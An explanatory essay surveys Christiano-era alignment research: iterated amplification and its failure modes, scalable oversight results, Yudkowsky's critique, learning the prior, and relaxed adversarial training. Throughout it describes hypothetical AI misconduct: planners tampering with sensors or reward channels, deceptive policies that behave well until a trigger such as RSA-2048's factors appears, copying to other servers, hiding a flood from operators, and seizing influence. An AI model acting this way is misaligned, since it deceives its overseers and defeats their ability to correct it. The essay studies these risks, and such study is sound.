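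| Part of the argument | Premise | How it could fail in the bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The person judges sensibly and in good faith | The planner favors her own street |
| Distillation, reward | The scores reflect what the overseer wants | A₁ hides a missed driver's break where the group does not look |
| Distillation, robustness | The agent stays aligned on inputs unlike its training | A₁ pursues something else on the first day of a transport strike |
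| Amplification | The group gains ability without gaining new aims | The group settles on a procedure that maximizes the planner's approval |

Christiano had not formalized the argument and was not sure that anyone could do so completely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), by contrast, treats alignment as ensured because everything the stronger AI can do originates in human supervision. But that origin does not ensure alignment, since the reward in the maze example also came from human designers and the program could still learn to head for red objects.

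Errors can also grow when every premise is nearly true. Suppose A₀ gives a harmful answer once in a million, the group consults it 1,000 times per judgment, and a single harmful answer corrupts the judgment. The group then fails about once in 1,000 judgments. If A₁ learns to fail at the same rate and the next group consults A₁ 1,000 times, about 63% of that group's judgments are corrupt. Christiano recognized that the chance of failure might increase exponentially, and said that amplification would then have to satisfy a stronger condition. An obvious candidate is that the group must be more reliable than its members. Having three copies vote on each answer would reduce a failure rate of one in 1,000 to about three in a million if the copies failed independently, but copies of the same model will tend to fail on the same questions.

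A second argument concerns capability. It needs three conditions:

- For every level of capability below the maximum, there is some agent below that level which amplification would raise above it.
- Amplifying a better agent never gives a worse group.
- Distillation produces an agent at least as capable as the group or as the learning algorithm allows, whichever is lower.

Christiano allowed for abilities that can't be ranked against each other, but the argument is easier to follow if capability is a single number. Let L be the level that the learning algorithm could reach with a perfect reward, and let s be the lowest level that no agent in the sequence exceeds. Suppose s is below L. By the first condition, some agent B below s would rise above s when amplified. Some agent A in the sequence must be at least as capable as B, since otherwise B's level would be a lower ceiling than s. By the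 second condition, A would also rise above s when amplified. By the third, the next agent in the sequence is also above s, which contradicts the definition of s. Therefore s cannot be below L.

The first condition requires more than steady improvement. Suppose amplification always closes half the distance to level 100. Starting from zero, the agents reach levels 50, 75, 87.5 and so on. Each agent is better than the last, but none reaches 100, so a benchmark that reaches 150 will stay ahead forever.

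In 2017 Christiano thought there was a very good chance, "perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train aligned agents as capable as the best model-free ones. He named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty.

### What the overseer costs

The group's judgments are far more expensive than the agent's actions, so it should judge only some of the episodes and let a learned reward function predict the rest. Christiano's estimate of the overhead amounts to

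overhead = s + f × c

where s is now the slowdown from learning the reward and making the agent robust, f is the number of judgments per agent run, and c is the cost of one judgment, measured in agent runs.

Suppose training takes a million episodes and the group judges 1% of them, using 100 agent runs per judgment. The 10,000 judgments take a million runs, so the total compute doubles even if s is zero. If each judgment takes 1,000 runs instead, the total is 11 times the benchmark's. Christiano's 20% figure assumes a much lower rate of judging. It includes 10% for s and another 10% for judging 0.01% of runs, at 1,000 runs per judgment.

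If a fixed fraction of episodes is judged and each judgment takes a fixed amount of compute, the overhead grows in proportion to the benchmark's compute, so it can't be sublinear. For it to be sublinear, the agent would have to need judgments on a smaller and smaller fraction of episodes as training gets longer. If 1,000 judgments at 100 runs each were enough for a million episodes, and 10,000 were enough for 100 million, the overhead would fall from 10% to 1%. Christiano's list of open problems includes semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns from a few scored examples and many unscored ones. Progress on that would reduce the fraction of episodes that need judging.

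Training the earlier agents in the sequence also takes time. If every agent took equally long to train, a sequence of ten would take ten times as long as training the last one alone. But if each takes only 20% as long as its successor, all the earlier agents together add 25% to the last one's training time.

None of these figures includes the planner's labor. If she spends an hour on each of 10,000 judgments, she will need about five years of full-time work to train one agent.

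### The 2018 experiment

One way to save labor is to train a second model to imitate the person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei did this in the first experiments with the method, which they called iterated amplification (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, 2018). They trained their agent to answer questions and used supervised learning for distillation, so the agent learned to predict the group's answers and received no rewards.

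Their system has an agent X, an expert H, and a model H′ that imitates H. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions by asking X a series of subquestions and combining the answers.
2. H′ learns to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without the subquestions.

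In one of their five tasks, X is given a permutation of up to 64 items and must find where an item ends up after the permutation is repeated as many as 63 times. To find an item's position after 12 repetitions, H asks X where it is after 6, and then where an item in that position goes after 6 more. For 13, H also looks up one further repetition. At first X answers at random, so H can solve only 2 and 3 repetitions, which don't require X's help. Once X has learned those, H can use it to solve 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on up to 63. X eventually answers directly, without the steps that produced its training data.

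In the other tasks, X had to trace a chain of variable assignments, add up the values of a function that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and identify which tree in a forest contains a given point. No person took part in any of them. H was a short program that broke each problem down.

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, with modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. Producing each new example required running both X and H′ between 3 and 10 times, but X trained on each example about ten times, so producing the data took roughly as much computation as training on it.

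Small errors also accumulated in the experiment. X was always less accurate than the group it was imitating. The group, in turn, was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. X still learned the tasks, though the permutation task was at most a few levels deep.

These results support the claims about efficiency and stability more than the claim about alignment, because each question had a correct answer and H had no wishes that X could misinterpret or act against. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real tasks.

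They argued that people probably can. In their example, a person has to compare two designs for a city's transit system, and the real results won't be known for ten years. The person could ask copies of X about usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and one copy can estimate construction costs by looking for similar projects. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how to weigh a cost today against one in twenty years, and X is supposed to learn those as well. They added that the copies need not collaborate efficiently. If ten of them do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from. That is enough for progress in each round, but matching a benchmark requires the stronger condition that amplification can get past every ceiling.

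### Tests on newer models

Seven years later, iterated amplification had still not been tested on realistic tasks, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Two other studies from that year are relevant to parts of the construction.

One assumption is that a person with an AI's help can judge better than the AI alone. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment on tasks where the AI did better than the human participants. Two Qwen language models answered questions, criticized their own answers, and then criticized the criticisms. People judged from the final output alone. In four comparisons, on mathematics from China's college entrance exam and on an English test for Chinese university students, people were between 1.6 and 7 percentage points more accurate than the AI had been at the previous stage. These gains are encouraging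 but modest, and the experiment covered only a single round of judging, with no new agent trained on the judgments.

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied the whole chain. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They measured how well models of different strengths play four oversight games and used the results to calculate how often such a chain would succeed. They expressed the gap in general ability in Elo points, the units of chess ratings. In chess, a player who is 400 points ahead takes about ten points in every eleven. At a gap of that size, the calculated success rates were:

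| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates decline further for stronger systems. A chain that fails in about half of all cases in its best game is far too unreliable for an argument by induction. Christiano's overseer, however, has an hour for each judgment and thousands of copies to consult, which might narrow the gap considerably. The figures therefore don't refute the amplification premise, but they show how much amplification would have to improve oversight.

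### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his objections in 2018 alongside Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky called the approach exciting but did not think it worked as it stood.

Yudkowsky began with the amplification premise. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who speaks only English produces good answers in Chinese by following written rules. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the person inside does not, and the person cannot use the room's Chinese to order the dish they want. Similarly, thousands of kind people could carry out fragments of a calculation that none of them understands, and their kindness would not affect the result.

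He asked how people who have only one day, and can learn algebra in that time, could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses second derivatives. The only way he could see was for them to blindly operate some other intelligent program.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that aligned parts make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment results from specific optimization pressures, and he planned to start with agents that do no problematic optimization and combine them in ways that introduce none. He agreed that aligned agents can still carry out an unaligned search, and that amplification then faces the original problem again. He thought their real disagreement was about whether people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he wanted to settle that with experiments.

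This reply makes the premise more precise but gives little reason to believe it. The planner would have to recognize which ways of combining answers are harmless. Suppose the copies offer to generate 10,000 timetables and show her the one she will like best. Every copy is being helpful, but together they are optimizing for her approval, which is the problem the construction was supposed to solve. The 2018 experiment could not test for this because a fixed program decided how to combine the answers.

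A related criticism is that the property the induction preserves may not be well defined. The post *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* argues that "aligned" has no meaning separate from capacity. Its example is a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. A weak agent with this reward looks aligned because it never leaves those circumstances, but a stronger one can create circumstances nobody had in mind, where the match fails. Christiano considered this a robustness problem, which he wanted to solve separately from the problem of the reward. He also conceded that his abstractions might not make sense and that his approach could well break down at this point.

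Yudkowsky's next objection was about imperfect copies. He saw real promise in exact imitation, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But an AI capable of exact imitation would need all of the person's abilities and more, so somebody would first have to align that AI. If the copy is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy that is only slightly less intelligent than the original is probably safe, but one that people can't tell from the original might still differ in any way they can't detect.

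He compared this to ordering a program that solves Rubik's cubes. Anyone can check that it solves them, but the check will not reveal whether it also uses the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not rely on it. He hoped to make agents that could be much less competent than the original without being any less aligned. To do this, he wanted an overseer smarter than the agent, with some insight into its thinking, who could notice when the agent had chosen an action for a hidden effect. He also wanted a way to find any inputs that would make an agent behave badly, or to show that there are none. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely give up on the approach.

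In a later online discussion, a commenter found a gap in the plan to search for bad inputs. The overseer's competence is guaranteed only on average, so it might find the bad inputs of almost every possible agent but miss those of the agent it has just trained. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's tasks should consist of checking the current agent, so an overseer that failed at this could not do well on average. He hoped to conclude from this that the agent is aligned at most steps. The commenter replied that "most" could mean 99%, which leaves room for an unaligned agent in a sequence of more than 100 steps. A single unaligned agent may be enough to compromise later ones, since it helps to judge its successor. The robustness premise therefore still lacks support, and Christiano himself said that finding a working version of the search was a research goal.

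The last dispute was about speed. Yudkowsky remembered a version of the scheme that trained a million predictors and threw out the unfaithful ones, which would take a million times as much compute. He might have accepted a factor of 20. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", but he had already become pessimistic about that version and expected to find others that needed less compute.

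Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could get such a complicated recursive design to work with only six months of extra effort. Christiano answered that researchers could start early and practice on small systems. He compared the task to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of work at first, but the finished library can withstand more powerful attackers without new ideas. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of task at more than a third, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below 10%.

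The doubling in the 2018 experiment is well within both men's limits. But a short program supplied every decomposition in that experiment. Nobody knows how often an overseer would have to make judgments on a real task, or how long each would take, so a small overhead is still only a hope.

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) describes how approval direction can limit an agent's capability. An agent considers far more plans than a person could inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for its overseer. If the agent is inventing new technology, some of its plans will involve concepts that the overseer has never heard of, and the stand-in cannot evaluate those plans. Christiano's answer was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), but the post dismisses that whole family of algorithms as too weak to matter. One commenter suggested rewarding the agent for explaining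 each new concept using concepts the stand-in has already learned, and rejecting any plan the agent can't explain.

That would help with ideas, but reinforcement learning also produces skills that are hard to explain. Yudkowsky's example was a person who can reason aloud about Go but cannot learn from playing it. A bus agent that has seen a million simulated days may be able to tell which timetables recover well from delays without being able to say why. The planner's group can reward that skill if the simulator shows the delays. But if the benefits take ten years to appear, the group has to understand why the timetable is good, and it may not be able to.

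The 2026 post does keep one of Christiano's ideas. If an agent rates each plan by what its overseer would think of it now, a plan to deceive the overseer gets a low rating, even if the deception would later win approval. The post compares such an agent to a person who is proud of being honest because someone they admire values honesty. It offers no method for building the agent.

Even if the construction worked, other learning techniques would need their own aligned versions. Christiano thought the likely obstacle was reinforcement learning that plans extensively with a model of the world.

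## Planning with a learned model of the world

In March 2018, Christiano described a benchmark algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, compares many possible plans, and follows the one whose predicted results people would score highest. He thought such a system could plausibly outcompete humans decisively if its neural networks were powerful enough.

Suppose a town puts this algorithm in charge of the reservoir upstream. The system opens and closes gates, and it observes the river through water gauges and cameras. Its parts train in parallel:

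- A generative model predicts what the gauges and cameras will show after any sequence of gate movements.
- A reward function scores a sequence of actions together with the predicted observations. Townspeople score the sequences that look most promising to the system, and the reward function learns to predict their scores.
- A policy suggests the next action, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow.

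Tree search combines these parts. With ten gate settings to choose from every hour, there are a trillion possible plans for the next 12 hours, too many to compare, so the search starts from the present and adds one action at a time, like branches on a tree. The policy guides which branches to try, the generative model samples what would happen along them, and the value function estimates how well things will go beyond the point where the search stops. Most of the computation goes to the branches with the best results so far. Training then adjusts the policy to predict the best action the search found, and the value function to predict the search's estimate, so the next search starts from better guesses. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way, but it was given the rules of each game, whereas Christiano's benchmark has to learn how its world works.

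### Controlling the sensors

At first, the townspeople can understand why the system moves each gate. As it improves, its reasons become too complicated for them, and they can judge only whether the predicted pictures look good. Those pictures cover a small part of the valley. A dry street on the screen might mean that the street is dry, or that the camera is playing old footage. Christiano argued that sensors are generally easier to manipulate than the world, because there are far fewer constraints on what goes into a sensor than on what the world is like.

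Searching for the highest-scoring plan is much more dangerous than choosing a plan at random. Suppose one plan in a million corrupts the sensors without anyone noticing, and these plans score highest because corrupted sensors can show a perfect outcome. A single random choice would almost never land on one of these plans, but a search that compares ten million plans will find about ten of them and choose one.

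The townspeople could check the actions for signs of tampering only as long as they understood those actions. Christiano pointed out that even a system of human-level ability could work with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensors, or copy itself to another server to help with the tampering.

He considered two ways to write a better reward function and thought neither would work. The first is to reward outcomes in which people stay in control. But people can tell only whether they seem to be in control, and a system that gains from real control has an incentive to take it while making people think they still have it. The second is to reward outcomes that are good in themselves. That requires people to evaluate whole future worlds, and a world that looks appealing on a screen may not be good.

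Smaller experiments fit this account. In the four reinforcement learning environments of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), more capable agents typically earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once agents passed a capability threshold, so a weaker agent's good results did not reliably predict how a more capable agent would do. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a recent proposal of this design, in which agents get their reward from a neural network that takes in their interactions with the user and the environment.

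### Errors outside the training data

Even with better scores from the townspeople, the policy and value function could still learn the wrong goal, as the maze program can. Christiano expected them to begin as a "complicated soup of heuristics" that merely correlates with good performance. Training then rewards an increasingly precise understanding of what people want. He expected some of both outcomes from there. A policy can use that understanding to serve people better, or it can keep its own goals and learn that appearing helpful is a good way to reach them.

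A planner with the wrong goal would pursue that goal competently in a storm unlike any in the training data. If the same network controls every reservoir in the region, they may all fail at once.

The reward function is also a learned network, so it may give a very high score to some bad outcome that never came up in training. The agent needs a lot of control over its observations to reach the strangest ones. People can score such cases when they find them and retrain the reward function, or they can make the sensors harder to tamper with. Christiano worried that after enough rounds of these fixes, the only way left for the system to control its observations might be to physically overpower people.

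*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper directly provides the main system's training signal. The benchmark's reward function provides that signal directly. *Alignment UKAISI 2025*, a set of slides on the theory of alignment, lists reward hacking as inevitable for agents with bounded resources in large state spaces. The slides propose concentrating on the important parts of the state space, which requires someone to be able to identify them. That may be possible for a reservoir, but it is much harder for a system that plans across a whole economy.

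### The proposed counterpart

Christiano thought his research had a chance of producing a system nearly as good as this benchmark that "doesn't do anything terrible". It would use the same kinds of networks, the same data and the same tree search, but with three changes:

1. An amplified overseer, meaning a person with the help of many copies of the AI, supervises the learning of the world model. The model then describes the world in a form that the overseer can understand.
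2. An amplified overseer also supplies the reward, and works from the same representations. It can ask whether the street is flooded instead of how the street looks on camera.
3. The policy and value function train against inputs on which they would behave badly.

He set three conditions for competitiveness and three for safety. In terms of the parts of the system, they amount to this:

| Part | Competitive if | Safe if |
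|---|---|---|
| World model | It predicts about as well as a model trained directly on the observations | The process that builds it does not behave badly |
| Reward | The overseer's judgments guide plans at least as well as ordinary human scores, at little extra cost | Plans that score well do not depend on bad behavior |
| Policy and value function | The extra training hardly reduces performance | They do not behave badly on any input |

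Christiano wanted amplification to work without significant overhead but gave no figure. Success would therefore mean a planner that controls the river about as well as the benchmark at about the same cost, along with good evidence for everything in the right-hand column. Making the world model competitive is the hardest condition in the table to meet, because direct training can use any pattern that improves a prediction, and an understandable model has to use the same patterns in a form people can follow.

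### What counts as bad

The whole right-hand column depends on the word "bad", which Christiano left undefined, though he called "incorrigible" the leading candidate for its meaning. By that standard, a reservoir controller is bad if it hides a flood from its operators, preventing them from correcting it, but not if it only misjudges a storm.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) gives two conditions for a usable notion of acceptable behavior, which he attributes to Christiano. First, people can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. Second, requiring acceptable behavior on every input should not make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

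Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. "Never flood the town" is too strict, since a severe enough storm will flood it whatever the controller does. "Never falsify a gauge reading" is easy to obey, but a controller could obey it and still mislead people by choosing which readings to show them. Christiano preferred this approach because finding a definition between these two doesn't require settling every question about human values. But until someone finds one, nobody can check a claim of "no bad behavior on any input".

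Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), offers a definition precise enough for theorems. The setting is the off-switch game, in which an agent decides how to act while a person may want to turn it off. His agent has five separate scores:

- deference to the person
- keeping the off switch usable
- truthfulness
- low impact on the world
- a bounded reward for the task

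The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower score can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task can add at most 1 point and any loss of deference subtracts 10, the agent can't come out ahead by defying, however well it does the task. Nayebi proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the game when the agent sees only part of the situation, and provides guarantees for multi-step versions.

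This is progress toward the missing definition. It helps less with the table's last row, because the guarantee applies to an agent that acts on these five scores, and a trained policy may have learned to pursue something else.

There is also little experimental work. Max Harms, who argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal and not a constraint on other goals, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially nobody had followed up his theory with benchmarks, training runs or papers. Christiano hoped that an imperfectly corrigible agent would help people correct it, because it would prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, disputes this.

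### Learning the prior

In 2020, Christiano proposed "learning the prior" as a way to meet the condition on the world model. A network's predictions about unfamiliar cases depend on which patterns the training method happens to favor. He described this as using the wrong prior, where a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. He proposed using people's prior instead.

Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photographs of dogs. There is a labeled set D, in which every husky happens to stand on snow, and an unlabeled set D′, in which some huskies stand on grass. The people who do the labeling don't know the breeds. A network trained on D may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then get the dogs on grass wrong. The alternative works as follows:

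1. People judge how plausible various texts Z are as instructions for labeling dogs. A model learns to predict their judgment, Prior(Z).
2. People look at a photo x, take Z as given, and estimate how likely each label y is. A model f(y | x, Z) learns to predict their estimates.
3. A search finds the text Z* with the highest value of

   log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z),

   where the sum runs over the labeled photos in D.
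4. People use Z* to label a random sample of D′, and a final model learns to imitate them on the rest of D′.

The first term favors instructions that people find plausible, and the second favors instructions that fit the data. Suppose D contains 20 huskies. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and people give it a prior probability of one in 1,000. Another defines a husky by the white pixels, and gets one in ten million. If both give each photo's correct label a probability of 0.9, the totals (in natural logarithms) are:

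- wolf-like dog: −6.9 − 2.1 = −9.0
- white pixels: −16.1 − 2.1 = −18.2

The sensible text scores higher although the two fit the data equally well. But if the pixel rule gave each correct label a probability of 0.99 and D contained 100 huskies, the totals would be −17.4 for the text about wolf-like dogs and −17.1 for the text about white pixels, so the wrong text would score higher. The search would then need to find a better text, such as "a husky is a wolf-like dog, and these photographers worked in winter". A person who read that would know to apply only the first half to a dog on grass.

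The models imitate people only on examples like those they trained on, and people do the generalizing from snow to grass. People have only Z to rely on, so the system gains nothing from knowledge it leaves out of Z. If the system instead made predictions directly and added an explanation, nothing would force the explanation to match its actual reasoning.

For the reservoir, D could be the records of ordinary years and D′ could be future storms. Z would contain whatever can be learned from the records about soil, rainfall and the river, in a form the overseer can use to judge a plan.

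### Why the right Z is hard to find

Step 3 is a harder search than ordinary training because gradient descent needs a direction in which to improve, and there isn't one for a text. Christiano and Barnes suggest that people could propose texts and a model could learn to imitate their proposals, which would narrow the search. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this part because it is an ordinary machine learning problem.

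Many patterns are also hard to put into words. Barnes doubts that verbal descriptions of dogs can compete with the unconscious recognition that comes from seeing examples, even though people are good at vision. It is much less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. A few pages of notes would also make the system only about as good as a person who has read them, and worse than a person who has practiced on D for years.

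Christiano's first answer was to let Z become enormous. Z might be a library, or trillions of words that another model produces on request. The overseer would use amplification or debate to find the relevant parts.

The size of Z makes Prior(Z) hard to judge, because the judge has to know which statements in Z depend on each other. Geoffrey Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* (2022) illustrates this with paraphrases. Suppose each of four statements has a probability of 0.9. If all four say in slightly different words that huskies look like wolves, the probability that they are all true is about 0.9. If one of them is instead about tomatoes, that probability falls to about 0.8.

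A thousand paraphrases of one fact should contribute about −0.1 to the objective, but treating them as independent would give −105. That error is large compared with the difference of 9.2 that decided between the two husky texts in the first example.

Rohin Shah suggested that two AI debaters could keep halving Z until they disagreed about a single sentence. He accepted that a person could not immediately judge that sentence given the rest of Z, so the debate would have to continue. Irving answered that he did not know what such a debate would look like, and that a form people could check might not exist or might take work to find. He hoped that looking at a few statements at a time might be enough. A debater who chose the statements could exploit that limit, much as people lie with statistics.

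The other answer is to make Z a neural network with notes attached, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People can then treat a circuit that finds ears or fluffy coats as a black box and understand only how it contributes to the answer. Prior(Z) is supposed to ensure that the notes are true. For example, if a neuron labeled "snow" could activate the one labeled "husky" without any sign of ears or fur, people would find the combination implausible and give it a low prior. This works only if they understand the network well enough to notice the connection.

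Christiano came to accept this version about a year after his proposal. He wrote that a competitive Z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that the problem might in some sense be the original one reframed. Irving also considered it a likely endpoint. The task is then close to extracting what a directly trained model has learned.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* reports from an interview with Barnes that she did not think anyone had yet come up with a version likely to work. She still thought the direction was right, and that impractical versions would do roughly the right thing. So learning the prior makes the condition on the world model much more precise, but there is no known way to satisfy it efficiently enough to be competitive.

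### Training against described inputs

The last row of the table requires a policy that behaves well on every input, including those that never came up in training. In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, looks for inputs on which the policy behaves badly, and the developers train the policy to behave better on them. Christiano gave a simple reason to expect the adversary to miss some of these inputs. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the twentieth takes 12 days and the fortieth takes about 35,000 years.

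Training the policy for longer might make later failures less likely, and Hubinger calculates by how much. If the policy behaves acceptably on n training inputs, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure on m later inputs is m / (m + n + 1). After a million good training inputs, the chance is 1% for the next 10,000 inputs and 50% for the next million. If the developers could recover from one failure but not from two, the chance of an unrecoverable failure in the next 10,000 inputs would be about one in 10,000.

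These figures assume that nothing distinguishes the later inputs from those in training. A deceptive policy would check for such a difference. It might behave well until its input gives the year as 2030 or contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. An adversary cannot test the policy on those factors without first finding them.

Christiano's solution was to ask the adversary only for a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An amplified overseer examines the policy and judges how it would behave on inputs of that kind. In Hubinger's version, the policy's penalty for a description α is

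P(α occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behavior, given α).

Suppose the upstream gauge is offline in one input out of 500, and the overseer thinks the policy would falsify its report in 10% of those cases. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities, 0.0002. Including the probability of the situation keeps the penalty small for situations that will almost never occur. The description "an input on which the policy behaves unacceptably" is also permitted, but it makes the adversary's job trivial and leaves all the difficulty to whoever estimates the probabilities.

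Amplified copies of the policy write the descriptions and estimate the probabilities, so a policy that has already gone wrong could protect itself. Hubinger suggests using an older version that people still trust, and checking often enough that the policy cannot learn to deceive that version between checks. Even a trustworthy overseer has to estimate the probabilities well and find a worrying description for any bad policy. It can do this by penalizing any policy it does not understand.

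The overseer's suspicion does not help it recognize a good policy, so training must also be able to find a capable policy that is transparent enough for the overseer to be confident in it. Hubinger considers this the most critical requirement, and his scheme has little chance of working without it.

Training on the overseer's verdicts could also make them less reliable. Christiano warned that many rounds of selection might eliminate the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought a team that was at all unsure of its methods should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

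In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried ordinary adversarial training on a language task in which the system had to continue stories without introducing an injury. This should have been a favorable case, because "avoid injuries" is a much clearer rule than "be corrigible". A note later added to the team's summary, which accompanies BlueDot Impact's narration of *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*, describes the summary's tone as "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results".

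Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary alter some of the network's internal computation, so that the adversary would not have to construct a complete input. Researchers have since tested this on vision and language models, and found that it can protect against failures for which they had no examples. This result is the more promising one for the reservoir, because nobody has examples of next century's storms. However, the table's condition allows no bad behavior on any input, and greater robustness does not guarantee that. To meet the condition by search alone, an adversary would have to find the worst input every time, using only the resources available to the developers.

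## A perfect black-box optimizer

In June 2019, Christiano set machine learning aside and posed the alignment problem for an imaginary box that always finds the best answer. The box, Opt, takes a program U that gives a score to every string of n bits. It returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = argmaxₓ U(x), for x in {0, 1}ⁿ

The box does this with only n times the computation needed to calculate one score. Christiano asked whether people could use such a box to build an aligned AI, or whether broad access to it would end in disaster.

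A bakery chain considering 40 sites for new shops can describe any plan with 40 bits, one for each site. If U calculates a plan's profit, trying every plan takes about 1.1 trillion evaluations of U. Opt finds the best plan with as much computation as 40 evaluations.

No real procedure can do this for every U. A lock with 40 switches may open for only one setting, and each failed attempt rules out only the setting tried, so a person who can only try settings may need all 1.1 trillion attempts. Dai concluded from this point that an AI can keep up with one built from Opt only by using Opt itself as a black box, and Christiano agreed. Opt is therefore the main component of both the benchmark and the counterpart.

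With gradient descent, a researcher has to ask both whether training will find the best program and whether that program is aligned. Using Opt instead removes the first question.

### A benchmark made from two calls

A string of bits can encode a program, so Opt can also search for programs. Christiano builds the benchmark in three steps:

1. Collect data from many sensors, including a reward channel.
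2. Use Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well.
3. Use Opt to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

In the bakery chain, the sensors might be tills and delivery trackers, and the reward channel a score that the owner enters every evening. M predicts how sales and scores respond to prices, orders and opening hours, and π chooses them. If M and π are each a million bits long, or 125 kilobytes, each call to the optimizer takes a million evaluations. The number of evaluations needed for brute force would be 301,030 digits long.

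Like the reservoir planner, π is unaligned because it could earn a high reward by tampering, in this case with the reward channel. If the channel is hard to tamper with and π plans far ahead, Christiano thinks π may competently acquire influence to secure a high reward.

The counterpart has to gain influence just as effectively on its operators' behalf. Its overhead should ideally tend to zero and be at most a constant factor. The benchmark makes two calls to Opt, so a counterpart that makes six calls of the same size uses three times as much compute. This is acceptable, but it would not be if the number of calls grew with the difficulty of the task.

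### A policy that answers questions

Christiano hopes to use Opt to find a policy π+ that answers questions with "everything π knows". The owner could ask π+ what would be best to do and act on the answer. The answer would draw on all of π's knowledge about gaining influence, so asking π+ would be competitive with running π. Christiano also hopes π+ would know enough about human preferences to be corrigible.

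This requires a score that π+ can maximize only by giving good answers, and an argument that a suitable π+ exists and is only slightly more complicated than π. Opt needs more evaluations as the number of bits grows. If π has 1,000,000 bits and π+ has 1,010,000, searching for π+ takes 1% more evaluations than searching for π. If the developers have to find π before they can score π+, a third call of about the same size increases the benchmark's evaluations by half, which is still a constant factor.

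Christiano used "everything π knows", a phrase he called slippery, to mean roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π earns a high reward. For example, π might stock up on flour every August. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that flour prices will rise in September. Stocking up has an 80% chance of earning a high reward if prices rise and a 20% chance if they don't. Learning that π earns a high reward therefore raises the observer's probability of a price rise from 50% to 80%, even if π's code contains nothing about prices.

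Christiano expects this inference to be simpler when Opt finds π, because π is then optimal. A policy from ordinary training might stock up out of harmless habit. Later work on latent knowledge aims to define the phrase precisely for trained networks.

He did not say how π+ should be scored, and a perfect search makes a bad score more dangerous. If the owner scores answers by how convincing they are, and some program of the permitted length can fool her into giving top marks, Opt will return a program that scores at least as high, while ordinary training might never find such a program.

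### Why amplification does not transfer

For ordinary machine learning, Christiano would train π+ by iterated amplification. Copies of each agent help judge the next one, so there is no single score to maximize. The score for the tenth agent is undefined until the ninth exists, so each agent needs its own call to Opt. Training twenty full-size agents therefore takes twenty times as much computation as training one.

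The total is much lower if the early agents are small. Christiano suggested that copies of an agent with n/2 bits could oversee an agent with n bits. If this continues downwards, the cost is proportional to

n + n/2 + n/4 + n/8 + … < 2n,

so the whole sequence costs less than twice as much as its last member, however many levels it has. If each agent is a tenth of the size of the next, the total is only about 11% more than the cost of the last one.

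These totals assume that calculating a score takes the same amount of computation at every level. If each judgment requires running 1,000 copies of the overseer, the judgments will use far more computation than the searches appear to save. The small agents also have to be good enough to judge larger programs. Agents of 500,000 bits each, working together, would have to judge the best million-bit program. With tenfold steps, which require less computation, the overseers would have only 100,000 bits each. Christiano thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

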